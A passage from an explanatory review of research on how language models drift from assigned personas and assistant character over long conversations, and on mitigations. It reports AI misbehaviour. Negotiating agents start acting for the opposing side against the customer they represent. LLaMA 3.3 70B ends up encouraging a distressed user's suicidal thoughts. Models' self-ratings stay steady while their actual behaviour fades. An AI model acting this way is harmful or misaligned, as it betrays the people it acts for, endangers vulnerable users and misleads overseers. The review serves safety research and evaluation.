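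The largest model drifted more than the smallest at four developers and less at three. Results for the three developers with published model sizes all fit Choi and colleagues' claim, but the models in each row also differ in training and sometimes in generation, and the differences at Alibaba and Google are small. LLaMA 3.3 70B is a counterexample, with a gap of −0.03, although its close relative LLaMA 3.1 70B was among the models that changed most in Choi and colleagues' experiment.

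A small gap can also be misleading. Opus 4.1 gave personal answers after both the filler and the real session, scoring only 0.88 and 0.93 out of 3, so it had little assistant manner to lose.

All 23 models read the same transcript, so the differences between them must come from the models themselves. This removes the partner problem, but most of the models were continuing a conversation that another model had written. The gap measures how far they take on that other model's style, and they might behave differently after a long session of their own.

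The topic probably matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tracked a pattern in models' internal activity that indicates how assistant-like they are. Models stayed close to their usual assistant state in conversations about coding and writing, but moved well away from it when a simulated user discussed emotional problems or asked about AI self-awareness. Choi and colleagues' questions about family, death and painful memories are closer to the emotional conversations, which may partly explain why LLaMA 70B models look so different in the two studies.

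Ding and colleagues repeated their test on 57 sessions with fewer models. Drift was already present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and declined slightly afterwards. If the same happens in personal conversations, much of the change may have come before Choi and colleagues' first questionnaires. The size of the gap also depended on which model judged it. Claude Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges, though the judges largely agreed on which models drifted more.

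In September 2026 they added newer models, whose gaps varied widely. Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, the largest in the study, while Fable 5.1 had 0.16 and GPT-6 had 0.01. The earlier Opus 4.8 had a gap of 0.04. Anthropic has not published the size of either Opus model, but both belong to the same product tier, so a model's tier is a poor guide to how much it will drift.

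## Whether assigning a persona keeps a model stable

The size comparison used no personas, so it doesn't show whether a model will stay in an assigned character. Choi and colleagues tested this in a second, smaller experiment with GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 405B, which they describe as the two models that drifted most. GPT-4o had retained the fewest factors of the nine models, but the choice of the 405B model is less obvious, because LLaMA 3.1 70B had retained about as few and its scores had moved more consistently.

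The researchers wrote 20 personas for each of two groups and gave each persona a name, gender and age. The "high-influence" personas are emotionally sensitive and empathetic, and Choi and colleagues expected them to change more during a conversation. The "low-influence" personas are outgoing and goal-oriented. Each conversation paired two similar personas, because Frisch and Giulianelli's work had suggested that contrasting ones affect each other. Each model held ten conversations per group. The paper says the persona texts are in an appendix, but it doesn't include them, so readers can't tell how much of a life story each persona was given.

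### What the counts show

The recounted figures below come from the paper's detailed tables. The last column shows the average Kendall's W across the 34 factors outside the friendship questionnaire. Kendall's W measures how consistently scores moved.

| Model | Persona | Retained, as published | Retained, recounted | Average W without friendship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | none | 5 | 5 | 0.07 |
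| GPT-4o | low-influence | 2 | 2 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o | high-influence | 6 | 12 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | none | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | low-influence | 16 | 15 | 0.04 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | high-influence | 10 | 10 | 0.07 |

Choi and colleagues swap the low and high figures twice in their text, once for each model. Their tables label them consistently, so the figures here follow the tables.

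The largest discrepancy concerns GPT-4o with high-influence personas. The detailed results show no significant change in any of its six friendship factors, but they are missing from the retained factors in the summary table. Including them doubles the total number of retained factors from 6 to 12. These personas may have rated their partners near the top of the scale from the start, which would leave no room for a rise.

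The smaller sample is a more serious problem. Ten conversations give 200 rows of scores instead of 400, so a factor counts as changed only when W reaches about 0.015, twice the earlier threshold. A W of 0.016 is marked as significant but 0.014 is not, which fits this estimate. A model could therefore show more unchanged factors with a persona than without one even if its behaviour were the same.

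Halving the number of rows shrinks the pairwise test statistics by about 30%, which allows a rough correction. If the no-persona results shrank by that much, GPT-4o would retain about 10 factors and the 405B model about 13. Compared with those figures, LLaMA's 15 and 10 factors no longer look like an improvement over having no persona, and neither does GPT-4o's 12. GPT-4o's 2 with low-influence personas looks worse than before.

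The averages of W have the opposite bias, because W tends to be higher by chance when it is calculated from fewer independent conversations. This may explain some of GPT-4o's rise from 0.07 to 0.12 or 0.13. LLaMA's W fell to 0.04 with low-influence personas despite this bias, which is the best sign in the data that a persona can steady how a model describes itself. With the same personas, LLaMA's answers about its partner became friendlier more consistently than they had without a persona, with friendship W values of 0.40 to 0.57 against 0.21 to 0.30.

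The type of persona also affected which scores moved. In both models, the emotionally sensitive characters' scores on the love-of-money questionnaire fell sharply, with W values from 0.27 to 0.46. LLaMA's goal-oriented characters hardly changed on that questionnaire, and their six scores for work interests also stayed steady.

### Staying constant and staying in character

None of these counts measures persona fidelity. If a model told to play a ruthless manager answered as a polite assistant at all three snapshots, its scores would count as retained. A model that took on the role only gradually would count as drifting. To measure fidelity, the researchers would have needed a target score for each character, and they don't report any.

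The models may not have been able to see their personas when they filled in the questionnaires. The questionnaire prompt in the paper has no place for a persona, so if Choi and colleagues used it unchanged, the models had to infer their personas from the transcript.

Choi et al. cautiously say that assigning a persona "may not help", and their results support this, since neither type of persona reliably made both models more stable. They also conclude that a model's own characteristics matter more than the persona. Two models with ten conversations per condition are not enough to establish that, especially when the type of persona made a difference within each model.

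A later experiment shows how much a model's questionnaire answers can differ from its behaviour. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. Each model talked for 18 turns with a neutral partner that only asked simple follow-up questions. At turns 6, 12 and 18, the model rated its own symptoms on a 36-point scale. Three of the seven models also rated every conversation so far as observers, including those by their own model, without seeing the persona instructions.

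The self-ratings hardly moved. With the high-symptom persona, they averaged 28.2 at turn 6 and 28.4 at turn 18. Over the same turns, the observers' average rating fell from 17.5 to 14.0 for that persona and from 13.2 to 10.8 for the moderate one. The drop differed considerably between models. With the high-symptom persona, it was 5.5 points for GPT-5.1 but only 1.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues suggest several explanations besides a fading persona. The topic may have moved away from situations where symptoms would show, the bland partner may have given the model little to react to, or the raters may judge long texts differently from short ones. The raters also agreed less by the end. However, they read the whole conversation each time, including the opening, which showed more symptoms, so their scores may understate the change in the last few turns.

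The steady self-ratings are easier to explain, since the model could read its persona in the prompt each time. But in Luz de Araujo and colleagues' much longer dialogues, Big Five scores moved back towards the models' defaults. A model with no persona also rated its own ADHD symptoms as moderate, at about 15, while observers rated them at less than 2. Choi and colleagues used only self-description, so they could have missed a persona fading from the conversation and recorded changes that a conversation partner would never notice.

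### What moves a model out of its role

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drifted from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues proposed attention decay as a cause. When a model produces a word, a mechanism called attention determines how much weight each earlier piece of text receives. The system prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, so its share of the weight tends to shrink.

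How well a model keeps its persona depends on the content of the conversation as well as its length. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, models drifted from their assigned characters much sooner when given ordinary requests than in interviews of the same length. Interview questions keep referring to the role, while a request for a recipe invites the model to answer as an assistant.

The conversation partner can also pull a model out of its role. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino et al. 2025), LLM agents negotiated hotel bookings, car sales and supply contracts. One agent acted for the customer and the other for the seller, each with its own goals and private information. Sometimes an agent began to speak for the other side. In one example, the customer's agent proposed a package as if it worked for the hotel, and the hotel's agent accepted the offer without comment.

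An LLM judge checked more than 2,500 conversations for this behavior, and it agreed with human reviewers in 91% of a sample of 150. The behavior appeared in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Customer agents showed it more than seller agents, perhaps because training gives models more practice at serving customers than at acting as customers. Reasoning models showed it in 32.8% of conversations and other models in 37.7%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. Model size made little difference in the one family with published sizes, where the rate was 11.5% for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 9.1% for the 70B model.

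Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, but most conversations ended before turn 10, so this figure doesn't show what would happen in longer ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 rarely echoed, but when they did, it began around turn 3 or 4. Choi and colleagues' experiment could hardly have detected echoing because it paired similar characters, and if two empathetic characters copy each other, both remain empathetic.

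Some topics move models away from their default assistant character even when nobody has assigned them another. *The Assistant Axis* measures this shift using activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers had three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded each model's average activations in each role. For each model, they subtracted the average across roles from the average for its ordinary assistant replies. This gave a direction, the "Assistant Axis", along which they could place any later reply.

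They also found that pushing a model's activations slightly away from the assistant end of this direction made it more willing to fully adopt another identity, and pushing harder often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Emotional conversations also moved models away from the assistant end, while coding didn't, so Choi and colleagues' results from personal questions are more relevant to companion chatbots than to coding tools.

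Models can still drift in coding sessions, however. Ding and colleagues tested two of the three models from *The Assistant Axis* after real work sessions, most of which involved coding. LLaMA 3.3 70B hardly changed, as *The Assistant Axis* would predict, but Qwen 3 32B sounded less like an assistant after all 57 sessions. The two methods may measure different things. Ding and colleagues scored stated preferences and feelings, and steering activations along one direction did not reproduce the change in those scores.

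### Methods that reduce drift

The simplest remedy is to remind the model of its role. In September 2026, Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, LLM judges rated the student's symptoms in the latest stretch of conversation on a scale from 0 to 54. Some reminders came at fixed times, and others came only when the score had moved too far from its starting point. Each reminder was visible to the model for a single reply.

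| Reminder | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder, fixed times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two-sentence reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona repeated, fixed times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona repeated, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Instructions on specific behaviours, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

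Without reminders, the character had almost disappeared by the end. Repeating the full persona worked somewhat better than a short reminder, and waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no clear overall advantage over a fixed schedule. Each reminder helped only briefly. When the researchers repeated the persona at fixed times, scores rose slightly across the intervals with a reminder and fell by about 5 points across those without one, though that drop includes the early decline before the first reminder.

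The most effective method used another LLM to compare the student's current behaviour with its behaviour at turn 4 and write a few sentences on what to correct. Its 87%, like the other percentages, covers only the period after turn 8, when reminders could start, but most of this group's fall of nearly 8 points seems to have come earlier. The LLM writing the corrections also saw scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges used to measure success, so some of the gain may come from coaching the model on those symptoms.

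When Shekkizhar and colleagues reminded agents of their roles during negotiations, the conversations became disordered. Instructions not to act for the other side also failed in the most susceptible model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept echoing in 64% to 73% of conversations whatever the prompt. Making each agent state its role in a separate field with every reply worked better, reducing echoing to 9% in the GPT and Claude models. The researchers didn't test this on the Gemini 2.5 models because of technical problems, so the 9% excludes the model with the highest rate.

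Ding and colleagues tried to restore the default assistant manner rather than an assigned persona. After a long work session, they inserted a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI without aesthetic preferences and showed it how to give a one-line answer. In Claude Sonnet 5, this raised the average assistant score from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3. Similar exchanges about unrelated topics such as unit conversions raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16, so part of the benefit comes from any structured interruption. Stating the instructions both before the session and just before the test question worked at least as well, with a score of 2.99.

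These scores are less impressive than they look, because the reminder practically gives the model the answer to questions about its favourite programming language. Opus 4.1 scored 2.77 after the inserted exchange, compared with 0.88 after filler text. "Restoring" doesn't describe this effect accurately, because the exchange made Opus 4.1 far more assistant-like than it was at the start.

Other methods change the model itself or its internal workings, which users of commercial chatbots can't do. Li and colleagues proposed guaranteeing the system prompt a minimum share of attention. Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) trained a model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for staying consistent with a persona over several turns. According to Leins and colleagues, this cut inconsistency by more than 55%.

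*The Assistant Axis* takes a different approach, called activation capping, which pulls a model's activations back only when they leave their normal range along the axis. The researchers report fewer harmful or bizarre replies without a loss of ability. However, capping keeps a model close to its default character, so it could interfere when a developer wants the model to play a different one.

These methods have not been ranked on a common test. The 87% refers to symptoms in a role-play, the 9% to agents speaking for the wrong side, and the 55% to a training measure of consistency.

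### Why this matters for safety

A developer who tests a model's character only in short, fresh chats may miss changes that appear later in a conversation. In one case in *The Assistant Axis*, LLaMA 3.3 70B talked with a simulated user in emotional distress. Its activations moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis, and it eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Capping the activations mitigated this. Users in such distress are also among the people most likely to be harmed by a change in the model's character.

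Drift can cause less visible harm when agents act for people. Shekkizhar and colleagues looked for echoing only in the 93% of negotiations that ended in a deal. A company that tracked completed bookings would have counted every case they found as a success, even when the customer's agent had argued for the hotel.

The direction of the change also matters. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' experiment, models refused more unsafe requests as their characters faded. A model playing a villain may therefore become safer when it returns to its default, even though it has failed to maintain its persona. Drift is more dangerous when a model leaves its default assistant character and the developer tested the safety of only that character.

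Asking the model about itself is a poor way to detect either kind of change. In Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues' experiment, the self-ratings stayed steady while the behaviour faded. Developers would learn more by scoring the model's behaviour at several points in long conversations, including emotional ones.
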